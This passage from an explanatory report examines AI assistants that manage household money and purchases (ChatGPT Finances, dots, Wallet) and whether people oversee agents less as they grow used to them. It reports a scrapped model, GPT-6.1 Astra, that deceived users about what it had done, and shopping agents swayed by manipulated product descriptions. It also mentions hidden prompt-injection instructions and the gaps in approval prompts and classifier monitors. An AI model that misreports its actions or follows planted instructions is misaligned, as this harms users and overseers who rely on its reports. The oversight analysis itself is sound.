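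Ekaterina Hertog, who studies AI and society at Oxford, objects in The Inquirer that technology doesn't fix an unequal division of work, and that often "women start managing another thing". Lovell says that she manages "the digital brain of the family" while her husband "manages the body". He does the meal planning and cooking, though, and is the first person the school calls in an emergency, so the split may be fair. When he wants to know the names of another child's parents, she tells him to look in Maple. He no longer has to ask her, which is a small relief, but she still has to keep the information up to date.

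People may also use the time they save to meet higher standards. Ollie's chief executive, Bill Lennon, compares the app to running water and household appliances. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that such inventions made housework less exhausting without giving women much more free time, partly because families came to expect cleaner clothes and better meals. Kwait used to rely on stir-fries and grain bowls, and now asks Ollie to "be more inventive". The variety is a benefit if she enjoys it, but if her family comes to expect a new dish every night, she will spend some of her five hours cooking it.

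None of the people quoted by The Inquirer measured the time they saved, and people who dislike an app tend to stop using it, which makes them less likely to be interviewed. The Inquirer also cites a 2023 study in which experts from Britain and Japan predicted that automation could cut the time spent on domestic tasks by 39% within a decade. They rated grocery shopping the easiest of 17 tasks to automate and physical childcare the hardest. But a forecast of hours would miss much of the anticipating and monitoring, which a parent can do in the shower or at a desk. The relief that Johnson and Lovell describe still seems believable, because both name a particular worry that has gone away.

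An assistant that does only the visible part of organising family life would relieve a parent of very little, according to a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate co-written by Avni Patel Thompson, who was building a family assistant called Milo. For a child's football season, the visible part is putting the matches in a calendar. A parent also has to find the field, note the shirt colour, sign up to bring snacks and work out who can drive.

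This makes such an assistant hard to keep within narrow limits. To take over the whole football season, it would need to read the family's email, see both parents' calendars and send messages in their names. A parent worn out by the hidden work has good reason to grant those permissions but little energy left to check how the assistant uses them. Couples could divide the checking as they divide other chores. If one partner set up the assistant, the other could review next week's calendar on Sunday evening, which would also give the passenger user a regular chance to object.

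## ChatGPT in 2026: from money questions to making purchases

Alexa could switch on a lamp or order batteries years before it could help with a family's budget. ChatGPT developed in the opposite order. People first asked it questions about money, then OpenAI let them link their bank accounts, and since November 2026 some users have been able to have it buy things for them.

More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced account linking. The later steps in the table come from that announcement and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

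| Date in 2026 | What ChatGPT could do | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Read linked bank, card and investment accounts | US Pro subscribers |
| June 25 | The same | US Plus subscribers |
| August 25 | Carry out tasks on websites where the user has signed in, asking before any payment | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| September 21 | Read the user's credit report and score | US Plus and Pro subscribers |
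| September 29 | Keep working between conversations, through agents called dots | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in some countries |
| October 2 | Read linked accounts | US Free and Go users |
| November 13 | Pay with the user's card through ChatGPT Wallet | US Pro subscribers |

ChatGPT could already commit a household's money before Wallet. From August, it could complete some bookings and payments on a website once the user had signed in and confirmed. OpenAI's examples included finding utilities for a new apartment and signing up for the right plan.

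Each step also required a separate decision from the user. Linking a bank account, for example, does not add a card to Wallet. A user could still move from budgeting questions to AI shopping through a series of sensible decisions.

Pro costs at least $100 a month, so the first Wallet users are a small group who can probably afford a bad $30 purchase. Account linking reached free users 140 days after Pro subscribers. If Wallet took as long, free users would have it in early April 2027, though OpenAI may well move more slowly with payments.

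### What ChatGPT sees in a linked account

The account-linking feature is called Finances. It uses Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 banks and other financial institutions. The user signs in to their bank through Plaid and selects which accounts to share. Plaid then passes on balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. The data keeps syncing automatically, so the permission is ongoing. Credit reports come separately from Experian, a credit bureau, and update monthly.

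OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, lists what ChatGPT cannot do through it, including moving money, paying bills, making trades and changing retirement contributions. These limits apply only to Finances. According to the same page, other companies' plugins can support trades inside ChatGPT, with their own confirmations. A user who remembers only that "ChatGPT can't trade" may not realize that a plugin could make trades possible.

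Read-only access can restore some of a household's awareness of its spending. The dashboard lists subscriptions with their prices and next charge dates, information that inattentive subscribers in Einav and colleagues' study lacked. But it helps only if users look at it, and a live graph of electricity prices did not get more households to open their utility's app.

Access to a user's accounts can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user earning $110,000 a year asks for help saving a little more. ChatGPT gives general tips when no accounts are linked, but with linked accounts its answer includes the user's spending from February 1 to May 9, a proposed limit for each category and promised savings of about $705 a month.

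Those limits would save between $240 and $345 a month, not $705. The user spent about $1,620 on dining in those 98 days, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed limit of $450 would save about $50, though the plan counts it as $200. The total comes from repeating this calculation for shopping, transport and groceries, and accepting the plan's $30 for subscriptions. ChatGPT also advises the user to move $500 a month into savings automatically. Unless they already had money left over each month, they would be at least $155 short, which is how Digit's customers ended up with overdrafts.

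This is one illustration on a marketing page, and the model behind Finances scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own test of personal finance tasks. Still, anyone with a calculator could find the mistake in five minutes, and a user who sees their own restaurant bills in the answer may feel less need to check it.

### What ChatGPT remembers

Besides the account data, ChatGPT can save "financial memories", which are details the user mentions in conversation. OpenAI's examples include money owed to the user's parents and rent split with a partner. These memories make later answers more useful, since a bank statement doesn't show that a $900 transfer to Mum was a loan repayment. They also give ChatGPT information about people who never agreed to share it. The same happens when one partner links a joint account that includes the other's purchases.

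Removing all this takes several steps. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, and Plaid deletes its data for that connection in the same period, subject to its own policies. Past conversations stay until the user deletes them. Users delete financial memories and tax documents separately, and deleting a tax document does not remove the tax estimate.

If a woman disconnects a joint account from ChatGPT after a divorce, any earlier answers about it stay in her chat history, such as one saying that the account held $8,200 and that her husband spent too much on golf. A temporary chat avoids some of this because it can't create memories or use linked accounts, but that also means it can't answer questions about her accounts.

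### Dots

A conversation with ChatGPT normally starts when the user types something, but a dot can start one itself. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns the user's preferences while working with them. OpenAI expects people to appreciate a dot most when it delivers finished work they hadn't yet thought to ask for. Since late October, some US users have also been able to text with their dot, which can send the first message.

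*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who was impressed. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

The insurance form, like a child's football season, required broad access, in this case to private documents. A dot that keeps this access could next offer to compare premiums. That would be helpful, but the user only asked for help with the form.

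### How Wallet pays

Wallet adds a way for a dot to pay. Combining OpenAI's descriptions with Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, a purchase goes like this:

1. The user adds a card to Wallet once, by asking their dot.
2. The dot finds the product and prepares the order on the shop's website.
3. The user sees the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
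5. The card network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The dot pays with the token, so neither it nor the shop sees the real card details.

The user keeps the card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. The shop still handles delivery and returns.

Approving a purchase does not guarantee that it goes through. OpenAI tells users to check the shop's confirmation afterwards, because some websites don't support purchases by agents and fraud systems can mistake a legitimate purchase for theft. A father who approves a birthday present on Monday could find out on Saturday that the shop cancelled the order. Users therefore have to check both before and after a purchase.

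The token protects the card number, and the fingerprint makes it likely that the right person approved, but neither makes the purchase a good one. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes the same distinction in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026): "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." If a woman asks her dot for a winter coat and approves one for $140, she has judged that the coat is worth $140 to her, but she has left the dot to judge whether it was the best coat for the money. The approval screen may not help her check, because the items, the total and the card don't show which coats the dot passed over.

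### How shopping agents choose

Researchers have therefore studied what AI agents buy when people leave the choice to them. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and sent agents running on several leading models to shop there. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so they could measure how much each one affected the choice.

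The agents mostly responded to prices and ratings in the direction a sensible shopper would, but the strength of their response varied widely between models. They also chose products in the top row more often, although a product's position on the page doesn't affect its quality. The columns they chose from most often differed between models. Two households making the same request could end up with different products because they subscribe to different assistants.

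The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the shop endorsed. Avoiding sponsored products is good for anyone who distrusts advertising, but favouring endorsed ones is good only if the shop endorses products because they suit customers. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a seller's product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents, small changes could substantially increase the seller's share of sales. A household whose agent was swayed this way would see nothing wrong, since the product it received would match its description.

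Bansal and colleagues (2025), a mostly Microsoft team, found a different weakness in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A person hiring a plumber in an emergency might also take the first offer, but an agent is under no such pressure and could easily wait for a second quote.

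Both experiments used now-outdated models, and newer ones may choose better. The artificial shops are also simpler than real ones. Even with better models, the main difficulty for a household would remain, because the household sees only the result it got and not the others it could have had.

Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, ran an experiment called *Project Deal* (2026) in which its model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals. Employees with a stronger version of Claude got better deals, but those with a weaker version didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. The deals involved small sums among colleagues at one AI company, so the result might not carry over to a family buying a washing machine. The result is plausible, though, because nobody told the employees with the weaker version what the stronger one would have got them.

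Human shoppers also buy from the top of the search results and rarely know what they missed. Someone who used to buy the first coat they saw may do better with an agent that at least compares prices. The agent's mistakes are a problem mainly for people who used to compare carefully and now rely on the approval screen instead.

### Why OpenAI keeps adding to it

OpenAI's stated reason is that people want help finishing what they start. In the Finances announcement, it said it wanted to "go beyond answering questions" and help users act. It gave the example of a user who asks for a credit card recommendation, learns their chance of approval and applies, all inside ChatGPT with help from the software company Intuit. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, told CNBC that Wallet was "the next step" for someone who had found something to buy, as quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets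 AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

When Finances finds a duplicate subscription, the user still has to log in and cancel it, and many would happily hand that over too. Each task the assistant takes on leaves a small chore that makes further delegation attractive. But a user who began by asking how to pay less interest and ends up applying for a new credit card has gone some way beyond the original question.

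OpenAI also needs to earn money from people who don't pay for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, and nearly 100 million people were paying for it at the end of September. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, an earlier shopping feature, Fortune (2025) described it as a big step towards making money from ChatGPT's users, many of whom paid nothing. Advertising is another source of income, and OpenAI has published guides for businesses that want to run campaigns in ChatGPT.

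OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to CNBC reporting cited by Constantin. That weakens its incentive to push people towards buying, but it could add a fee later. To use invented numbers, if a tenth of the 1.1 billion users who don't pay spent $50 a month through their agents and OpenAI took 2%, it would earn about $110 million a month, or $1.3 billion a year.

A fee of that kind would change OpenAI's financial interest in the approval step. If a user sees the approval screen, decides they don't need another coat and closes the app, the step has served the user but cost OpenAI a dollar or two. With a subscription and no fee, OpenAI loses nothing on the coat and may keep a satisfied customer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, already plans to fund Muse, the company's free consumer agent, with a cut of transactions.

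Competition pushes in the same direction. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told reporters to expect a mass-market agent "for billions of people someday". A company that requires a fingerprint for every order may seem slower than competitors that don't.

### How many people use AI for their money

The 200 million people a month who ask ChatGPT about money are the largest group in any published figure, but that figure comes from the company that was launching a finance product. It also counts people who asked a question, which is very different from linking a bank account or letting ChatGPT make a purchase.

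Surveys have the same two problems. Banks and payment companies commission many of them, and "using AI to manage money" can cover anything from asking once what an overdraft is to letting an agent pay the rent. Lloyds Banking Group, for example, announced in November 2025 that more than 28 million British adults were using AI to help manage their money. Lloyds was preparing an AI assistant for its own customers at the time, so it had a reason to want a high number.

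A survey can be right even if the people who ran it have an interest in the result. It is safe to say that asking AI about money is now common. There is much less reason to think that buying through an AI is common, because OpenAI opened Wallet only three weeks ago, and only to users on its most expensive plan.

### When OpenAI pulled back

Instant Checkout is the best evidence that a company's agent does not always gain more authority. OpenAI announced the feature in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and retired it in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it made errors and that few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them a fee. OpenAI now recommends that most sellers have customers check out on the seller's own website, although it is still testing a payment screen inside ChatGPT with a few marketplaces.

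OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout because the product worked badly and sellers disliked the price. No one has reported that users' loss of control played a part, and OpenAI returned with Wallet eight months later. Instant Checkout shows that commercial failure can limit expansion, but it is little evidence of whether a company would hold back a product that sold well and left people less aware of their spending.

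Sellers can impose limits too. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, even though its own assistant can buy a product automatically when the price falls. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and some banks block them as well. These companies are protecting their own interests, but when an agent can't book a flight, someone in the household has to look at the flight before booking it.

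OpenAI also showed restraint in one way that did concern users' awareness. The day before it launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on an earlier model. An approval step is of little use if the agent then misreports what it did, so scrapping Astra probably helped Wallet's future customers more than another fingerprint check would have.

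OpenAI chose to require a security check for every Wallet purchase, which is more restrictive than its earlier plans called for. In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced that agents would eventually complete purchases without a manual checkout each time (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). OpenAI could have launched Wallet that way for small purchases.

### What would show the approval step weakening

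OpenAI expects users to drop that check over time and delegate purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Oversight would then depend on what those limits are and who sets them.

Some wallets already make approval optional. Fortune (2026) described PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay launched in July 2026 for people who use ChatGPT or Claude. The user adds money, which their agent can spend at shops that accept agents. The user can limit it to purchases under $100 or ask for a notice before each one, but doesn't have to do either. A limit per purchase also doesn't cap total spending, since 20 purchases of $99 come to $1,980. Keeping only a small balance in the wallet is the better safeguard.

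Good spending limits could give a household more control than approving every purchase. For example, a user could let the agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries until the end of March, then check the total each Sunday instead of approving each item. A general limit of $150 a week with no end date would have the same weekly maximum, but the agent could spend the money on things nobody had considered when setting it.

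The default setting matters more than the range of options, and OpenAI has already relaxed the default in a related feature. On September 14, 2026, it changed the permissions for people who newly connect their health data to ChatGPT. Unless they had changed their general settings, ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time, though it would still ask before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a friend. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting.

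That is a reasonable justification, since the new default saves most people from changing the setting themselves. But if 10,000 new users resemble the old ones, up to 3,000 of them would rather be asked and now have to find the setting. OpenAI could one day apply the same reasoning to Wallet. Once most users have allowed their dot to spend $50 without asking, OpenAI could make that the default for everyone. Users who never opened the settings would then move from action with approval to action without it.

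The approval step can also weaken while the screen stays the same, if people stop reading it. OpenAI could measure this by tracking the share of known wrong purchases, including those later returned or disputed, that users reject at the approval screen. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and users reject 15 and return 5. Users then catch 75% of known mistakes at the approval step. If a year later they reject 5 and return 15, they catch only 25% there, although every purchase still requires a fingerprint.

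The raw rejection rate would not be enough, because it also falls when the agent gets better at choosing. The better measure still leaves out purchases that nobody recognises as mistakes, such as a coat that was also listed for $40 less two rows down. To find those, OpenAI or an outside researcher would have to compare a sample of orders with what else was available.

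## Whether people supervise assistants less as they gain experience

ChatGPT Wallet is too new for anyone to know whether its users will keep reading the approval screen. Programmers have been approving the actions of AI agents for longer, and the companies that make those agents keep detailed logs. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally required approval by default before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, though users could let it act without approval.

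In flight-simulator experiments on automation complacency, people became less attentive when the automation worked well. If the same is true of AI agents, people who have used one hundreds of times should supervise it less than beginners do. Experienced programmers approve fewer actions one by one, but it is harder to say whether they supervise less.

### What programmers do with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users who have different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, typically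 about 45 seconds.)

Both can be true because refusing approval and interrupting are different ways to stop an agent. A beginner who gets a prompt before each action can refuse the bad ones, so they seldom need to interrupt. Someone who has turned off the prompts can only stop a mistake by interrupting. Similarly, a parent teaching a child to cook may first have the child ask before touching the stove, and later watch from across the kitchen instead. The parent may be supervising just as well as before, as long as they keep watching.

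Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and some probably are. But users made 17% of all interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to go on alone. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions regardless of how closely they watched.

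An interruption rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of a beginner's 100 turns, and the beginner stops it 5 times. Suppose also that an expert takes on more difficult projects, so the agent goes wrong in 25 of the expert's 100 turns, and the expert stops it 9 times. The expert interrupts almost twice as often as the beginner but misses 16 mistakes, while the beginner misses 5.

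Fewer interventions can also mean that an assistant has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably had fewer mistakes to correct.

### How default settings and drop-outs affect the figures

Every new user started with approval steps switched on. A programmer who never wanted them might take a few weeks to find the setting that turns them off, and the change would then look like growing trust. Anthropic acknowledges that this could explain part of the rise.

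The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Programmers who distrusted the agent had probably given up on it long before then. If 20 of 100 new users always use auto-approval and 80 never do, and 50 of the cautious ones leave, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% among those who remain, even though nobody has changed how they use it.

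But drop-outs can't explain everything, because many users did loosen their settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Some of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that lets any Python program run allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Similarly, someone who lets an assistant read and answer the family's email may not realise that it could reset most of their passwords.

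On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. People who had set a different default kept it. The logs are now a weaker measure of users' trust, because someone who never changes the settings has no approval steps from the first day.

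The change also reaches people who don't write code. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Claude may therefore have started acting without approval for subscribers who used to approve each step, because Anthropic changed the default. The same could happen with Wallet if OpenAI relaxed its defaults. The classifier makes this safer than removing the prompts alone would, but it doesn't give the user any more say.

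### When approval becomes automatic

Anthropic justified the new default with the finding that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show that they had stopped reading the prompts, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they were able to say no. But people can reasonably disagree with a plan for many more reasons than with a routine command, so this comparison doesn't establish whether they read the prompts either.

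A better test is to plant a mistake and see who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%.

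Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The experiment supports the idea, with some reservations. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a person approving a $900 payment from their own account. That doesn't explain why they got worse as the prompts piled up, since they had nothing to lose at the beginning either. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to start with. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to remove the prompts.

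If approvals at home are anything like this, they are worth much less than they seem. In the earlier example of a couple checking their assistant's work, a $1 check that caught 80% of mistakes was worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $62.50. If the check caught only 13.6% of mistakes, that threshold would rise to about $370, and at 5% it would be $1,000. Tapping "approve" without reading costs far less than $1, but it gives the couple almost no protection.

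Asking less often should help, though probably not enough. Even at the start of a session, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands and missed 116. The human testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. The developer Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions for the agent in a web page or a file.

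An automated check may be less useful for household purchases than for code. Anyone who understands a command that wipes a database can see that it is dangerous, but an order for a $200 tent looks normal, and only the family knows it already owns two. A classifier could stop a payment to a fraudster or an order for 400 tents, but someone in the household would still have to catch the ordinary purchases that nobody wanted.

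### Monitoring at home

Anthropic argues that rules for AI agents should focus on whether people are in a position to notice a problem and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. The experiment with the testers supports not requiring approval for every action, but it provides no evidence that people are any better at monitoring.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces more material than its user can follow, and that long use wears down the skills needed to follow it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. On this view, an expert who interrupts often could still be getting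 worse at noticing what matters. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to slow users down at important moments and help them catch up on what has happened. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of work. It gives a good reason to measure people's monitoring skills over time, but it doesn't show that household users are losing them.

Monitoring also suits programming better than household business. A programmer often watches the agent work, can run the code to test it, and can usually restore an earlier version. A purchase takes seconds and may happen while everyone is asleep, so monitoring at home mostly means reading notifications afterwards and cancelling in time. Amazon, for example, gives customers 24 hours to cancel when its assistant buys something automatically. If a family stops requiring approval for a non-refundable flight,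 they can only read the confirmation email after it is booked.

Anthropic suggests, in discussing its own results, that checking an agent's work in finance may take as much expertise as doing it, which could make people slower to trust the agent than programmers are. A household that can't check the work might keep making the decisions itself. It might also let the agent carry on because nothing has visibly gone wrong, as many people do with their pensions.

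Households also get much less practice. In a later study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A couple who give an assistant three errands a week would need almost five years to reach 750 sessions. They may keep reading approval screens for longer than a programmer does because the screens remain unusual, but they also have more time to forget what they allowed in the first month.

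### Surveys that found falling willingness

Logs from one product can't show how people's attitudes to delegation change in general, because they leave out people who lose interest and stop using it. Repeated surveys of the same people can include those who stopped.

An abstract published by the podcast network WRKdefined describes a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. Their willingness to delegate tasks to AI and share information with it fell. The decline was pronounced in personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The abstract describes this as calibration, meaning that people adjusted their reliance as they learned rather than simply getting used to the technology.

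Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes what appears to be the same panel, which ran from late 2024 to mid-2025 with about two months between surveys and shrank from 1,007 people to 434. The loss of 57% of participants could have distorted the trend in either direction. The true decline was steeper if people who disliked AI got bored with the surveys and left, or shallower if busy enthusiasts left. According to the *AI Trends Wave3 Survey* questionnaire, the organisers tried to keep people by raising the payment with each survey and adding a $10 bonus for completing all six.

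The same questionnaire defined AI to include Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT. In early 2025, few households had an agent that could buy things or fill in forms, so people were mostly judging weaker assistants than today's. The decline is good evidence that using AI for longer doesn't automatically make people want to delegate more, but weaker evidence about what they would do with a 2026 agent that had booked their last three holidays without problems.

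Trust can also rise and then fall. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of people who considered AI reliable rose from 76.2% in the first survey to 83.3% in the second, then fell to 65.2% in the third. A study that stopped after the second survey would have reported growing trust. The paper describes the change as a clear upward shift, even though the last figure is the lowest.

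Average delegation can stay flat even when some people delegate more over time and others delegate less. In a study of 875 store managers who could delegate decisions to an AI system, managers who recognised what the system was good at tended to involve it more over time, while others tended to involve it less. The managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better, although this may only be because good managers were quicker to see where the system was useful. If households divide in the same way, half of them could be moving towards full delegation without any change in the average.

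A split like this would help reconcile the surveys with Claude Code's logs. The logs record the growing use of auto-approval by people who come to trust an agent and keep using it, but only a survey records the change of mind of those who come to distrust it and leave. Convenience creep would then mainly be a problem for satisfied users.

### Experiments that found people letting go

In two small experiments, people became more willing to delegate within a few minutes or days. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, tested 56 engineering students in Milan. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer presented as an AI model's and rated their trust in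 the system. They also said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate the job fully if they needed a similar video summarised.

The students chose to check in during 58.7% of the 392 trials and to delegate fully in only 12.2%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept some control almost four times out of five. But with each video, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by a factor of 1.22. Over the six steps from the first video to the seventh, the odds rose by a factor of 1.22<sup>6</sup>, or about 3.3. A student with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation after the first video would have about a 27% chance after the last.

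The students seemed to loosen control even though their trust in the AI did not show a similar rise. They may have become comfortable with it, or they may have been tired and picked the option that sounded like less work. Chiatti and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and say they can't distinguish these explanations. The estimated factor of 3.3 is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 9.3. And since nobody handed over a task, a careless choice had no consequences for the students.

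Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, studied a job closer to household organising. Their agent arranges a seminar series by emailing speakers, following up with those who don't reply and resolving date clashes. Ten people used it for an hour a day on two consecutive days, with simulated speakers. Their rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7.

Participants delegated more but kept a fairly sensible limit, becoming more relaxed about some tasks than others. Their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, while their comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to only 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send emails that had to clear up a misunderstanding hardly changed, because they felt these needed their own judgement.

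One participant began skimming output that the system hadn't flagged, because it flagged anything uncertain. This saves effort, but someone who reads only the flagged items will miss any problem the system doesn't flag. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the part of the system that decides what to flag was right 93% of the time.

Long and colleagues also tried the agent on three real events, run by two organisers over 4 to 12 days. Both found it useful, but they approved every action, so these trials can't show whether people would stop checking emails to real professors.

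### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults with some experience of AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an agent that could do the whole job. Household tasks averaged 2.09 and personal finance 2.07 on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), both close to "a moderate amount". Travel scored highest at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support lowest at 1.51.

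Respondents were slightly more likely to choose either extreme for personal finance than on average across all nine areas of life. They wanted the AI to do nothing in 18.7% of answers about finance, compared with an average of 16.0%, and to do everything in 17.0%, compared with an average of 15.0%.

The household tasks were finding recipes, adjusting the lights and heating, planning repairs, watching for dangers such as gas leaks, and choosing entertainment. The financial tasks were analysing financial statements, bringing accounts together, managing subscriptions, budgeting and looking after credit. Each person saw only one task from each area, which left fewer than 60 answers per task on average, too few to rank the tasks reliably. None of the financial tasks involved paying a bill or choosing an investment, and only managing subscriptions clearly included taking action, by cancelling or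 renewing them. The average of 2.07 therefore mostly reflects willingness to let an AI read and organise financial information.

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise a preference for "bounded autonomy" among respondents who wanted help, meaning that the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming" them. Another wanted proof that a subscription agent had cancelled the service. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, while 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, which may imply a final say but doesn't state it. People may take the approval step for granted, or it may not occur to them until something goes wrong.

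People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more, by 0.16 points on the five-point scale after adjustment for trust and other factors. Because the survey asked each person only once, it can't show whether using AI increased their interest or whether they tried it because they were already interested.

### Wishes, choices and behaviour

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Wheeler and colleagues recorded what people wanted from an imagined agent. The Milan students saw an answer before choosing, but did not have to live with the consequences. Claude Code's logs record what people did with their own work, but not how carefully they read before approving.

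The same man could produce all of these results. He says in a survey that he wants to approve every cancellation, and in a laboratory he chooses to check the AI's work. At home, he approves 97 out of 100 requests, each in the time it takes to find the button. He still thinks he should make the decisions, but he no longer uses the approval step to make them.

For this reason, falling willingness to delegate is not strong evidence against convenience creep, which by definition reaches areas that people did not intend to hand over. But a gap between people's wishes and their behaviour doesn't prove creep either. The man may have read the first 50 requests carefully, found nothing wrong and reasonably concluded that the rest were fine.

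To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow the same households for a year or more as they use an assistant with their own money, and measure how many of its mistakes they catch. The evidence so far, most of it from programmers, suggests that people who keep using an agent tend to stop approving each step, and that they read prompts poorly when there are many of them. It doesn't establish that experienced users supervise less overall, since some may have replaced a bad check with a better one.

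A couple can run a small version of the test themselves. Every few weeks, one partner adds an obviously wrong item to the shopping basket before the other approves the order. Someone who catches 80% of mistakes would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so if three of these items in a row are approved, the approval step probably isn't working.

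## Recorded incidents of assistants exceeding what users had delegated

Some people have lost money or files because of mistakes by AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2026, sorts 695 recorded incidents by what went wrong between the system and the people around it. In many of them the system went beyond a single request. In far fewer, a permission spread over time, which is closer to convenience creep.

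### Where the 695 incidents come from

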